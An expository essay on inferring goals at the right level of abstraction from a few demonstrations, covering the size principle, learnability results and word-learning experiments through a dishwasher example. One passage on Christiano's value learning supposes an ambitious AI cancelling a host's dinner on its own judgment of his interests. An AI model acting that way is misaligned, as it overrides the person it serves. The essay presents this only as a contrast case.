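# Choosing the right level of abstraction when inferring goals from few demonstrations

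## Why a few demonstrations fit many goals

In learning from demonstration, a learner watches someone perform an act or a short sequence of acts and infers what that person wants. The learner may be a child, a new flatmate or a household robot. Suppose the demonstrator puts a blue mug in the dishwasher. To finish the job, the learner has to decide whether to add just the other blue mugs, all the mugs, or the plates as well. The demonstration fits all three goals, and it still would if the demonstrator put in three more blue mugs.

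An imaginary kitchen holds 240 objects. Sixty are tableware, 12 of those are mugs, and four of the mugs are blue. Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner assigns a probability to each of four hypotheses about what belongs in the machine.

| Hypothesis | Objects covered | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blue mugs | 4 | 0.1 |
| Mugs | 12 | 0.5 |
| Tableware | 60 | 0.3 |
| All objects | 240 | 0.1 |

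Each account is a hypothesis, and the set of objects it covers is its extension. The four hypotheses have nested extensions, since every blue mug is a mug, every mug is tableware, and all tableware is among the kitchen's objects. If the demonstrator means mugs and the learner settles on blue mugs, the learner under-generalizes and leaves white mugs dirty. If the learner settles on tableware, it over-generalizes and puts the plates in too.

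Four hypotheses are a very small fraction of those that are logically possible. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a child who hears the word "dog" applied to a Dalmatian called Max. The word might cover all dogs, all mammals, Max alone, all spotted things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Kitchen objects can be grouped just as oddly, as in "the blue mugs and the toaster". Suppose a learner considered every possible set of kitchen objects equally likely. Exactly half of the sets that contain the demonstrated mug also contain the mug next to it, and exactly half also contain the cookbook, so seeing the first mug go in would teach this learner nothing about either. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, a learner can generalize only if it gives most logically possible hypotheses a probability of zero or close to it before seeing any examples.

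That starting probability is the prior. In the kitchen, "mugs" gets the largest share because people tend to favour categories of middling breadth, the so-called basic level. The likelihood is the probability of the examples if a given hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the examples are in. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis *h* and a set of examples *X*,

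$$p(h \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(X \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Each hypothesis's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses. This makes the posteriors add up to one, so if the posterior for "mugs" rises, the total for the other hypotheses must fall.

The learner can judge whether a new object belongs in the machine without first choosing a single hypothesis. For a plate, it adds up the posterior probabilities of every hypothesis that covers both the plate and the examples already seen, here "tableware" and "all objects". For a white mug, the sum also includes "mugs", so in this kitchen the learner always judges a white mug at least as likely to belong as a plate, whatever the demonstrations.

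### What positive examples can rule out

Demonstrations consist mostly of positive examples. People showing someone how to load a dishwasher rarely hold up each thing that should stay out. Positive examples can refute a guess that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad. Suppose the demonstrator means that only mugs go in. If the learner guesses that all tableware does, the demonstrator could load twelve mugs without contradicting the guess, since every mug is a piece of tableware. If the learner instead guesses that only blue mugs go in, a single white mug in the rack refutes the guess.

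*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) explains the logic behind this, starting from a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and let them propose other triples to discover it. People typically guessed something like "increasing by 2" and tested triples that fitted the guess, such as 6, 8, 10. Each time they were told that the triple obeyed the rule, and many became confident in their guess. The actual rule was "increasing numbers". Every triple that increases by 2 also obeys that rule, so testing only such triples could not show that the guess was wrong.

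With a demonstration, the learner instead starts from a case known to be right and checks whether the current hypothesis covers it, which Klayman and Ha call a positive target test. If Wason had shown a few varied triples of his own, such as 1, 5, 90, they would have ruled out "increasing by 2" at once. But positive target tests can only reveal cases that a hypothesis wrongly excludes. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower than the guess, every triple that fit the rule would also have fit "increasing by 2". To find the mistake, the learner would have had to propose a triple such as 1, 3, 5 and be told it broke the rule, or see one already marked as breaking it.

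In the kitchen, the learner could put a plate in the dishwasher and see whether the demonstrator takes it out. It might also notice a plate still in the sink when the dishwasher starts, though that is weaker evidence, since the dishwasher may have been full.

Linguists have studied the same difficulty in how children learn grammar. If a child's grammar permits every English sentence but also some that English doesn't, every sentence she hears will fit it, and without corrections she won't discover the error. One classic answer is the subset principle, under which the learner adopts the smallest hypothesis consistent with the examples, so that a later example can correct any mistake. In this kitchen, such a learner would assume the goal covers only blue mugs until it saw the demonstrator pick up a white one. It would often be unhelpful until then, and would stay that way if the demonstrator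 never happened to pick up a white mug.

Varied examples lead this cautious learner to generalize more broadly, and robot designers have built on the idea. *Teach and Grow* (2026) proposes an architecture for teaching robots from a few successful demonstrations. In this design, a pattern that the robot has seen with only one instrument keeps a narrow scope, while a strategy that recurs across interchangeable objects can support a broader one.

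A white mug refutes an overly narrow hypothesis only if the demonstrator never slips. People do put the wrong thing in the dishwasher, and a learner who allows for that will treat one odd item as strong evidence against the hypothesis, or occasionally as an accident. Examples can't refute an overly broad hypothesis, but they can make it less likely. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a learner who hears the made-up word "fep" applied to one Dalmatian and then to three more. The extra dogs rule out no meaning that the first left possible. Yet "Dalmatians" now seems a better bet than "dogs", since four random dogs are unlikely to all be Dalmatians. The size principle formalizes this reasoning.

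### Hypotheses that merely overlap

"Tableware" includes all mugs, but "mugs" and "blue things" overlap without either containing the other. The four blue mugs fit both descriptions, while a white mug fits only the first and a blue tea towel only the second. Xu and Tenenbaum illustrate this pattern with a furniture shop, where words for kinds of object (table, chair, shelf, vase) overlap with words for materials (wood, metal, plastic, stone), so that a wooden chair falls under one word of each sort.

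With "mugs" and "blue things", positive examples can rule out either hypothesis. A white mug rules out "blue things", and a blue bowl rules out "mugs". If both go into the machine, the learner has to look for another hypothesis, perhaps "tableware". When one hypothesis is nested inside the other, examples that fit the broader one can rule out only the narrower one.

When hypotheses overlap, the learner must also choose which way to generalise. "Blue mugs" lies inside both "mugs" and "blue things", so a learner who widens it must decide whether to drop the colour or the kind of object before deciding how far to go. The four hypotheses in the kitchen example drop the colour first, so the learner only has to decide how far to generalise.

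Sets of movements can be nested, just as sets of objects can. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a study of robots that learn from one to three demonstrations, gives the example of someone placing a mug on a coaster. The task might be to put the mug down, to put it down on the coaster, or to put it on the coaster while keeping it upright. Each added requirement shrinks the extension, which here is the set of movements that would count as success. The learner faces the same difficulty as with the dishwasher, because an upright placement on the coaster satisfies all three descriptions.

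### The chain of ends

"Level of abstraction" can mean how broad a category the goal covers (this mug, any mug, any dish). It can also mean the goal's position in a chain of purposes, each serving the next. For example, the demonstrator lifts the mug to load the dishwasher, loads the dishwasher to get clean dishes, and wants clean dishes because guests are coming.

The standard philosophical treatment of such chains comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which describes a man at a pump who is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, replenishing the water supply of a house and poisoning the people who live there. Someone who keeps asking him "Why?" will draw out these descriptions one after another, because the answer is often "a further description of the same action", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry puts it. Anscombe holds that the descriptions form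 an order, in which each gives an intention behind the action as the previous one describes it. The order ends once the man has said what makes the thing he wants desirable, since there is then no further "What for?" to ask.

Categories are ordered by inclusion, while goals are ordered as means to ends. Learners who agree about which objects count as mugs can therefore still infer different goals, and the difference shows as soon as circumstances change. If the dishwasher breaks down, a learner who took the goal to be loading the machine keeps loading it, while one who took the goal to be clean dishes washes them in the sink. A learner who understood that guests were coming might wash a few things by hand, then lay the table.

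A higher-level goal also doesn't always involve a broader category of objects. If the guests are coming only for coffee, getting ready for them may require the twelve mugs but not the soup plates. A learner therefore has to infer both the level of the goal and the breadth of the category, and a demonstration that settles one may provide little evidence about the other. For example, seeing several white mugs go into the machine is good evidence against "blue mugs" but almost no evidence about whether the goal is to get ready for guests.

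Many true descriptions of an act are not on the chain. Loading the mug also clears some worktop and makes a clatter. Anscombe's man is also doing other things with the pump handle, and she considers a version of him who knows that the water is poisonous but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She asks whether a person can settle what he intends just by saying what it is. An onlooker has a more basic problem, because an effect the demonstrator wanted can look exactly like one she merely put up with.

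### What makes a level right

The hypothesis that best predicts what a demonstrator does can still be wrong about her goal. Suppose she drinks only from blue mugs, so only blue mugs ever need washing. For months, "blue mugs" predicts what she washes more precisely than "mugs" does. If a visitor then leaves a white mug on the table, she would want it washed, and a learner that leaves it there has misunderstood her, even though its earlier predictions were all correct. Lapses cause trouble too. If she regularly forgets the mug on her desk, the best prediction of her behaviour includes the forgetting, but she would not want a helper to copy it.

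In an example from Anscombe, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man bought the wrong things. A model that only predicts demonstrations is like the detective's list. A learner inferring goals has to reconstruct the shopping list from the kind of evidence the detective has.

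A level of abstraction is right when it sorts new cases in a way the demonstrator would endorse. Zandonati and colleagues test for this by applying the inferred task in a scene new to the robot and checking whether the planned behaviour satisfies the user's true intent, regardless of how closely it resembles the original movements. They score separately whether the inferred description is equivalent to the intended one. Separate scores make sense because a learner with the wrong hypothesis can still behave correctly. In a test kitchen where every mug happened to be blue, for example, a learner that confused "mugs" with "blue mugs" would make no mistakes.

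"Would endorse" doesn't specify how much thinking the demonstrator gets to do first. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes two extremes in the essay *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*. A narrow learner grasps that someone is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and corrects only errors that the person would recognize as errors. An ambitious learner works from the person's preferences about the very long run and may pursue quite different subgoals for months or years if those serve the preferences better. In the kitchen, the narrow learner gets the dishes done before the guests arrive, while the ambitious one might cancel the dinner because it concludes that the host would be happier without guests. Christiano grants that the narrow approach may not be enough in the end, but thinks it can achieve more than it first appears to, partly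 because people have many clear instrumental goals that a machine could learn robustly.

Companies that build AI assistants face the same choice with users' requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave, says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. The document also distinguishes a person's request from the final goal behind it, and does not treat that goal as permission to do everything that would serve it. A model fixing one bug should point out others it notices, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them. If a request is truly ambiguous, Anthropic wants the model to ask.

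Asking helps only if the demonstrator has an answer. Christiano doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many cases, particularly for long-term preferences, and the doubt has some force even for washing dishes. A demonstrator who has never owned a cast-iron pan may have no view on whether it belongs in the dishwasher until someone shows them one.

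## How the number and variety of examples favour one level

The simplest way to learn from examples is to eliminate every hypothesis that an example contradicts. One blue mug contradicts none of the four hypotheses in the kitchen scenario. Under the subset principle, which linguists such as Robert Berwick developed in the 1980s, the learner then picks the narrowest remaining hypothesis.

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out when a learner can succeed from positive examples alone. The learner sees an endless stream of examples that eventually includes everything in the true extension, and it succeeds if at some point it reaches the right hypothesis and never leaves it. Angluin's condition, which *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) restates, is that every hypothesis has a "tell-tale", a finite set of examples that it covers but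 that no narrower hypothesis nested inside it fully covers. The learner must also be able to work out what the tell-tales are. In the kitchen that is easy because each can be a single object: a white mug for "mugs", a plate for "tableware" and a cookbook for "all objects". A learner following the subset principle will therefore eventually settle on the right hypothesis, provided the demonstrator at some point loads the tell-tale object.

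Not every list of hypotheses allows this. Suppose a list contains every finite set of whole numbers and also the set of all whole numbers. Any examples seen so far fit some finite set, so a learner who always picks the smallest set that fits will never guess "all whole numbers". If a learner does guess it and the true set is finite, no positive example will ever contradict the guess. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can succeed on lists like this from positive examples, a result that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes alongside Angluin's.

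These theorems concern what a learner eventually concludes, but someone loading a dishwasher has to act after seeing only three mugs. If the learner only eliminates hypotheses that conflict with the examples, three blue mugs are no more informative than one, because the second and third rule out nothing new. The same is true of the extra Dalmatians called "fep". Counting how often features appear doesn't help either, as Xu and Tenenbaum point out for word learning. Whether one blue mug has been loaded or three, 100% of the loaded objects are blue mugs, 100% are mugs and 100% are tableware.

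### Deriving the size principle

Both methods ignore how likely the examples would be under each hypothesis. Suppose the demonstrator picks each object at random from those that belong in the machine. If all 12 mugs belong, there is a 1 in 27 chance that three picks will all be blue, but if only blue mugs belong, all three will always be blue.

To put this in general terms, write |*h*| for the number of objects that hypothesis *h* covers. The chance of picking any particular one of them is 1/|*h*|. For *n* independent picks, the chances multiply, which gives the likelihood

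$$p(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n} & \text{if } h \text{ covers every example in } X \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the size principle, and the second is ordinary elimination. Under the size principle, one blue mug favours "blue mugs" over "mugs" by 3 to 1, because "blue mugs" covers a third as many objects. Two blue mugs raise the ratio to 9 to 1, and three raise it to 27 to 1. "Tableware" covers 15 times as many objects as "blue mugs", so three blue mugs favour "blue mugs" over "tableware" by 3,375 to 1.

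The derivation assumes strong sampling, meaning that the demonstrator draws the examples from the set of objects the goal actually covers. If she picked objects for some unrelated reason and only then showed whether they belonged, every hypothesis that fitted the examples would have the same likelihood, whatever its size. The picks must also be independent. If she loads her favourite blue mug on three successive evenings, the evidence is closer to that from one independent pick than from three.

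The formula also allows the same object to be picked twice, which can't happen with a mug already in the rack. Correcting for this strengthens the effect a little. After three different blue mugs, the posterior for "blue mugs" is 0.92 rather than 0.84. The calculations below use the simpler, uncorrected formula.

### The kitchen, worked through

After one blue mug, the learner divides each prior by the size. This gives 0.1/4 = 0.025 for "blue mugs", 0.5/12 ≈ 0.042 for "mugs", 0.005 for "tableware" and about 0.0004 for "all objects". Dividing each value by their total, about 0.072, gives the first column of posteriors. The other columns use the same calculation with the size cubed.

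| Hypothesis | One blue mug | Three blue mugs | Three mugs of mixed colours | A mug, a plate and a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mugs | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Mugs | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Tableware | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| All objects | 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.005 |

Written as a formula, the rule for judging a new object *y* by adding up posteriors is

$$p(y \text{ belongs} \mid X) = \sum_{h \text{ covering } y} p(h \mid X)$$

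Hypotheses that don't cover every example have a posterior of zero, so they add nothing. Before any demonstration, a white mug has a 0.9 chance of belonging, since every hypothesis except "blue mugs" covers it. That chance falls to 0.65 after one blue mug and to 0.16 after three. The chance for a plate starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.08 after one blue mug and to less than 0.001 after three.

The table shows two patterns that psychologists have named. *Self-organizing maps and generalization* (2018) describes the numerosity effect, in which more examples within a given range make people less willing to generalize beyond it. In the variability effect, more varied examples make people more willing to do so. The second and third columns illustrate the variability effect, since they contain the same number of mugs and differ only in variety, and the favoured hypothesis moves up a level.

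The mixed mugs include a white one, which rules out "blue mugs". They are also all mugs, which counts against "tableware", and this evidence gets stronger with more examples. The chance that a plate belongs is 0.12 after a single white mug but 0.005 after three mixed mugs. Three examples are therefore enough to identify "mugs" as the right level, without any negative examples.

The subset principle gives the same answer as the Bayesian learner in every column except the first. There it gives "blue mugs", while the Bayesian learner leans towards "mugs", because the prior favours "mugs" by 5 to 1 and a single example favours "blue mugs" by only 3 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum find that, in general, the prior matters most after one example and the likelihood outweighs it as examples accumulate, until the most probable hypothesis is the smallest one that fits. The subset principle is therefore too cautious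 for a learner with one example, but sound once there are a great many.

### Allowing for slips

So far a single plate rules out "mugs" completely, however many mugs came before it. To allow for slips, suppose that each example has a 5% chance of being one, in which case it is a random one of the 240 objects. The probability of a particular example *x* is then

$$p(x \mid h) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{0.95}{|h|} + \dfrac{0.05}{240} & \text{if } h \text{ covers } x \\[2ex] \dfrac{0.05}{240} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

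Suppose the demonstrator now loads four mugs of mixed colours and one plate. The prior odds are 5 to 3 in favour of "mugs" over "tableware". Each mug multiplies those odds by almost 5, and the plate divides them by 77. The final odds are about 13 to 1 in favour of "mugs", so the learner treats the plate as a mistake.

The plate's effect depends on the other examples. After one mug, a plate puts "tableware" ahead by about 9 to 1, because the learner has little reason yet to think the goal is limited to mugs. If a second plate follows the four mugs and the first plate, the odds swing to about 6 to 1 for "tableware", because two independent slips that both land on plates are less plausible than a broad goal that happened to produce a run of mugs. Xu and Tenenbaum likewise allow that word learners may discount an anomalous example as an outlier. A learner that makes no such allowance switches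 to the broader hypothesis at the first odd item and may have trouble switching back, since no later example can refute that hypothesis.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used numbers instead of objects to test whether people generalize this way. He asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts only some of the numbers up to 100. They saw one or four accepted numbers, supposedly chosen at random, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

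When people saw only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resembled 16, so 8 was rated above 9 and 17 above 87. When they saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly all powers of two close to 1 and nearly all other numbers close to 0. When they saw 16, 23, 19 and 20, they rated numbers by how close they were to the examples, and the ratings fell below one half for numbers more than two or three above the largest example or below the smallest.

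The second set is consistent with "even numbers", but there are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only six powers of two, counting from 2. A lone 16 therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 8 to 1, and many other hypotheses remain plausible once the learner accounts for their priors and how many there are. Four examples favour "powers of two" by about 4,800 to 1. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, the leading candidates are ranges of similar size. "Numbers from 16 to 23" has eight members and "numbers from 15 to 24" has ten, so four examples favour the smaller range by only about 2.4 to 1. Many ranges remain plausible, and summing over them produces ratings that fall off gradually. The same calculation thus produces what looks like rule-following for the second set and judgement by similarity for 16, 23, 19 and 20.

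The prior still matters. Tenenbaum mentions "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" as a logically possible hypothesis that nobody entertains. It covers exactly the four examples, so its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". If people gave the two hypotheses equal priors, they would prefer the one with exceptions and not generalize beyond the four examples.

Tenenbaum compared three models with the ratings. The full Bayesian model, whose hypotheses were simple mathematical properties and ranges of consecutive numbers, accounted for 91% of the variation. A version without the size principle, which only checked whether each hypothesis fitted the examples, accounted for 74%. It did well with single examples, but its predictions did not become sharper with four. A version that always adopted the smallest hypothesis accounted for 47%, because it generalised too little except where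 one small rule stood out.

Eight people is a small sample, and a later analysis gives the size principle less support. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used a public dataset with 255 sets of examples, in which at least nine people gave yes-or-no answers about each number. They measured the gap between the model and people on a scale from 0 to 1. The full model with standard settings scored 0.36, and removing the size principle improved the score slightly, to 0.33. Removing the priors raised the gap to 0.66, and using only the single best hypothesis instead of averaging raised it to 0.60.

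On these data, priors and averaging look necessary, but size does not. The comparison isn't quite even, however. Bazigaran and Sohn tuned the full model's preference for mathematical rules over ranges, which shrank its gap to 0.30, but they did not tune the size-free version in the same way. The scores also average over all the sets, including those with one example, where size makes the least difference. The size principle is best at explaining the change between one example and several, which an overall average can hide.

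### Measuring the effect of size directly

A good overall fit may owe as much to a model's hypotheses and priors as to its treatment of size. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, looked for a way to see the effect of size by itself. They started from a standard model of similarity, in which two objects are as similar as the total weight of the features they share:

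$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

Here *f*<sub>ik</sub> is 1 if object *i* has feature *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of that feature. The equation has the same form as the rule for generalizing to a new object. A feature such as "has a handle" picks out a set of objects, just as a hypothesis does, and its weight corresponds to the posterior. If the priors are roughly equal, the size principle implies that a feature's weight is inversely proportional to the number of objects that have it. On a graph of log weight against log size, the points should fall along a line with slope −1.

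Testing this takes two ingredients, people's ratings of how similar the objects in a set are and a list of which object has which features. Peterson and Griffiths estimated the weights by regression, allowing no negative ones, and then correlated the log of each non-zero weight with the log of the feature's size. They did this for three groups of data:

- In 15 categories from a Belgian database, each with about 20 to 30 items and 200 to 300 features that people had listed, the correlation averaged −0.43. It was negative in every category and statistically significant in all but reptiles and mammals. Kitchen utensils, as it happens, showed the strongest effect, at −0.64.
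- In 17 similarity datasets from earlier research, it averaged −0.63.
- In five sets of 120 photographs, of animals, fruits, furniture, vegetables and vehicles, it averaged −0.42 and was significant every time. An image-recognition network supplied the features here, since people can't easily list every visual detail of a photograph.

The second group has the largest average correlation but is the least reliable. Few of its features received any weight, so hardly any of the individual correlations were significant, although the group as a whole was clearly below zero. The fish dataset has a correlation of −1.00, but this is based on only two features, and a straight line always passes through two points. One set of animals showed almost no correlation (0.01).

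Across the three groups, people give more weight to features that fewer objects share. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because the slopes varied considerably, even between nearly identical datasets, and Peterson and Griffiths could not find out why. The result also does not show that people reason about random sampling. Peterson and Griffiths report that Navarro and Perfors derived the same relation in 2010 without sampling, by assuming that people look for features shared by objects that closely resemble one another. Rating how similar a whisk and a ladle are is also a different task from inferring what someone wants done with them.

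### Which objects count?

The likelihood requires a size for every hypothesis, and it isn't obvious where the sizes come from. The example stipulates that the kitchen has 240 objects, but a real learner might count the things in the kitchen, the things by the sink or all the mugs in the world. If the answer depended entirely on what the learner counted, the size principle would be of little use.

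Some choices about which objects to count have little or no effect on the posteriors. If the learner counts the objects in 50 identical kitchens instead of one, every hypothesis becomes 50 times as large. Every likelihood then shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. Adding objects that only the broadest hypothesis covers has little effect. With another 1,000 tins in the pantry, no posterior after one blue mug changes by as much as 0.01.

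A different set of available objects can reverse this result. If the demonstrator is choosing only among ten objects beside the sink (three blue mugs, a white mug, two plates and four things that aren't tableware), picking three blue mugs is hardly a coincidence, since three of the four mugs are blue. With the same priors as before, "blue mugs" has a posterior probability of 0.28 and "mugs" has 0.60, compared with 0.84 and 0.16 when counting objects in the whole kitchen.

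Whether three blue mugs favour "blue mugs" over "mugs" depends on the ratio of all mugs to blue mugs. The prior favours "mugs" by 5 to 1, so the cube of that ratio must be more than 5, which requires more than about 1.7 mugs for every blue one. The kitchen has three for every blue one and the sink has 1.33, so three examples are enough in the kitchen but not at the sink. Six independent picks, all blue, would be enough at the sink too, because the ratio would then only need to be above about 1.31.

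Several conclusions therefore hold in any domain. If slips never happen, a white mug rules out "blue mugs", however many mugs there are. A narrower hypothesis can't cover more objects than one that contains it, so further blue mugs never favour "mugs" over "blue mugs". If every mug in the domain is blue, they favour neither. If the two sets differ in size, enough random picks from the narrower one will outweigh any prior that gives the narrower hypothesis a nonzero probability. The number of picks needed depends on the domain.

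When two hypotheses merely overlap, the setting can even change which one an example favours. In a kitchen with 12 mugs and 30 blue things, each blue mug favours "mugs" over "blue things". At the sink, where there are four mugs, three of them blue, and no other blue things, each blue mug favours "blue things".

The conclusion about slips also depends on which objects someone could pick up by mistake. The odds in favour of treating the plate as a mistake were 13 to 1, assuming that someone who slips could pick up any of the 240 objects. Including the 1,000 tins makes them much less likely to pick up that particular plate, and the odds fall to 2.6 to 1. If people who slip only pick up the wrong piece of tableware, which is perhaps more realistic, the odds rise to 44 to 1.

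When hypotheses cover ranges of measurements, their relative size depends on the quantity measured. Suppose one hypothesis covers plates up to 20 centimetres across and another covers plates up to 30. If the learner spreads its expectations evenly over diameters, the second hypothesis is 1.5 times as large as the first, and three small plates favour the narrower one by 3.4 to 1. If it spreads them evenly over areas, the second is 2.25 times as large, and the same plates still favour the narrower one, but by 11 to 1.

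Xu and Tenenbaum's model of word learning needed a size for each category, but nobody knows how many dogs a learner thinks there are. They instead used the average dissimilarity of the objects in each category, as rated by people. In an early version of the model, this made a single Dalmatian example about four times as likely if the word meant "Dalmatians" as if it meant "dogs", and three Dalmatian examples about 65 times as likely. The measure is psychologically plausible, but the sizes depend on the particular pictures and people in the experiment.

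A learner who is unsure of the domain can infer it along with the goal. Suppose the learner starts by giving equal probability to two domains, the whole kitchen and the ten objects by the sink. The demonstrator is more likely to pick three blue mugs if she is choosing from the objects by the sink, so the probability of that domain rises to 0.88. Averaging over the two domains gives "mugs" a probability of 0.55 and "blue mugs" 0.35. The learner would benefit from checking which objects were within the demonstrator's reach.

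## What word-learning experiments with adults and children found

Most of the evidence on whether people follow the size principle comes from experiments with made-up words. Learning a word from a few examples poses the same problem as the dishwasher case. In the first of three experiments, Xu and Tenenbaum tested 22 students at MIT and Stanford. Each student helped a puppet that spoke a different language and wanted, for example, all the "feps". The student saw one or three feps, then clicked on any others in a grid of 24 photographs.

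The grid always held eight animals, eight vegetables and eight vehicles. If the example was a Dalmatian, two more Dalmatians in the grid matched it at the subordinate (narrow) level. Two other dogs matched it only at the basic level, and a cat, a bee, a seal and a bear matched it only at the superordinate (broad) level. A set of three examples could be subordinate (three Dalmatians), basic (a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt) or superordinate (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). The vegetables and vehicles followed the same plan, starting from a green pepper and a yellow truck.

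After one example, the students chose 96% of the subordinate matches, 76% of the basic-level matches and 9% of the superordinate ones. After three examples of the same narrow kind, they still chose 95% of the subordinate matches, but only 16% of the basic-level matches and 1% of the superordinate ones. After seeing two more Dalmatians, most students stopped counting other dogs as feps. Psychologists call this narrowing the suspicious-coincidence effect.

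### Three toys, or one toy three times

Xu and Tenenbaum then tried the game with 36 children aged three and four, using real toys. Each child saw either one or three examples of each word. Children who saw one example chose 31% of the basic-level matches, and children who saw three of the same narrow kind chose 13%. The children's choices were noisier than the students'. Seeing three different kinds of dog, pepper or truck raised basic-level choices only to 47%, and the increase was not statistically reliable. Some children may have been reluctant to pick more than a few toys from a display of 24, and some seemed especially fond of the Dalmatians, which were based on a popular film.

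The comparison was also flawed because a child who saw three feps heard the word three times, while a child who saw one heard it once. If children learn words by tracking how often a word and an object's features occur together, as some theories hold, hearing "fep" more often might be enough to change what a child thinks it means, however many objects the experimenter names.

The third experiment removed this difference. It tested another 36 children of the same ages. For one group, the experimenter picked up a single pepper, called it a fep, put it down, and did this twice more. The other group saw three peppers and heard each one named once. The experimenter also asked about ten toys one at a time ("Is this a fep?"), and replaced the Dalmatians with terriers and the green peppers with chili peppers.

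After hearing one toy named three times, the children accepted 96% of the subordinate matches, 40% of the basic-level matches and 17% of the superordinate matches. After hearing three toys of the same narrow kind named, they accepted 94%, 6% and 0%. The children therefore responded to the number of different objects, not just to how often they heard the word. The size principle requires this distinction because only independent examples count under it.

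The table gives the percentages of basic-level and superordinate matches that the students and the children in the third experiment chose.

| Examples | Adults, basic | Adults, superordinate | Children, basic | Children, superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of one narrow kind | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three of one basic kind | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three of one broad kind | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

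When the examples were more varied, people extended a word to a broader category. Variety also made them more confident in a category they already favoured. Students applied a word to most other dogs after seeing a single Dalmatian, and to nearly all of them after seeing three different breeds. Children were less willing than adults to extend a word to all animals or all vehicles, perhaps because their idea of a vehicle is less settled.

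Coincidences can also affect how people generalize when hypotheses overlap but neither contains the other. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss a 2002 study in which Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell showed people an irregularly shaped object made of an unfamiliar material. People tended to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several almost identical objects, they switched to "a blicket", as if it named a kind of thing. The objects shared both a shape and a material, but Xu and Tenenbaum argue that people distinguish more shapes than materials, so each shape covers fewer objects and a repeated shape is a bigger coincidence than a repeated material.

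### How well the Bayesian model fits

To predict the students' choices, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a prior for each category as well as a size. They gave a category a higher prior the more its members differed from the most similar objects outside it, according to the students' similarity ratings. The model's predictions correlated 0.89 with the students' average choices, but after one Dalmatian it generalized to other dogs less than the students did. Multiplying the priors of the basic-level categories by ten raised the correlation to 0.99. The same change did not improve the fit to the children's choices, where the correlation was 0.91 without it and 0.89 with it.

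The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because it rests on only 12 averages, one for each combination of example set and level of match, and Xu and Tenenbaum chose the size of the boost to fit the adults' data. The failures of other models are more informative. A model based on each photograph's similarity to the examples gives much the same results for three Dalmatians as for one, and so does a simple neural network that learns which features accompany the word. The subset principle accounts well for the results with three examples, but not for the students' willingness to include other dogs after seeing a single Dalmatian.

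Two simplified Bayesian models also did worse. Without the size principle, the model generalized gradually from one example, as people did, but did not become more selective after three. When it used only the most probable hypothesis, it narrowed correctly after three Dalmatians but made the same all-or-none choices after one dog as after three different breeds.

### Examples side by side and one at a time

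Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that the narrowing came from visual comparison. Someone looking at three green peppers side by side might notice that each has a dark patch near the stem, then look for the same patch in the grid. That comparison is hard when the peppers appear one at a time, which is how people usually come across examples of a word outside a laboratory.

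The researchers first repeated the original task with 19 adults, showing the examples together. People chose 48% of the basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three of the same narrow kind. Another 20 adults saw the three examples in turn, each for one second. The sequence ran twice before the grid appeared and then looped until they finished choosing. In this group the effect reversed, and people chose 31% of the basic-level matches after one example and 53% after three.

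A third group of 19 people saw six examples one at a time, all at the same spot on the screen to make the differences between them easier to see. If each example counts as independent evidence, six should narrow the word's meaning much more than three. They still chose 52% of the basic-level matches, compared with 40% after one example, a difference that was not significant. Spencer and colleagues concluded that timing may constrain word learning more than the size principle does.

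The six-example result fits poorly with the Bayesian model, but it is not a clean test of how narrowing grows with the number of examples. Spencer and colleagues showed the six examples only one after another, a method that had produced no narrowing with three. Showing six side by side would have left little room for further narrowing, because three shown that way had already brought basic-level choices down to 11%. Comparing one, two and three examples side by side would give more information about how quickly narrowing grows.

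The studies also differed in the order of the examples. The students in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment saw single examples before sets of three, while everyone in the experiments that showed examples one at a time saw the sets of three or six first. To check whether this mattered, Spencer and colleagues ran two more experiments with the examples side by side but the sets of three first. They judged that the effect had survived, but their percentages suggest otherwise. People chose 25% of the basic-level matches after one example and 17% after three in one experiment, and 16% and 11% in the other. The gap had previously been 37 or 38 percentage points.

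### The order of the trials

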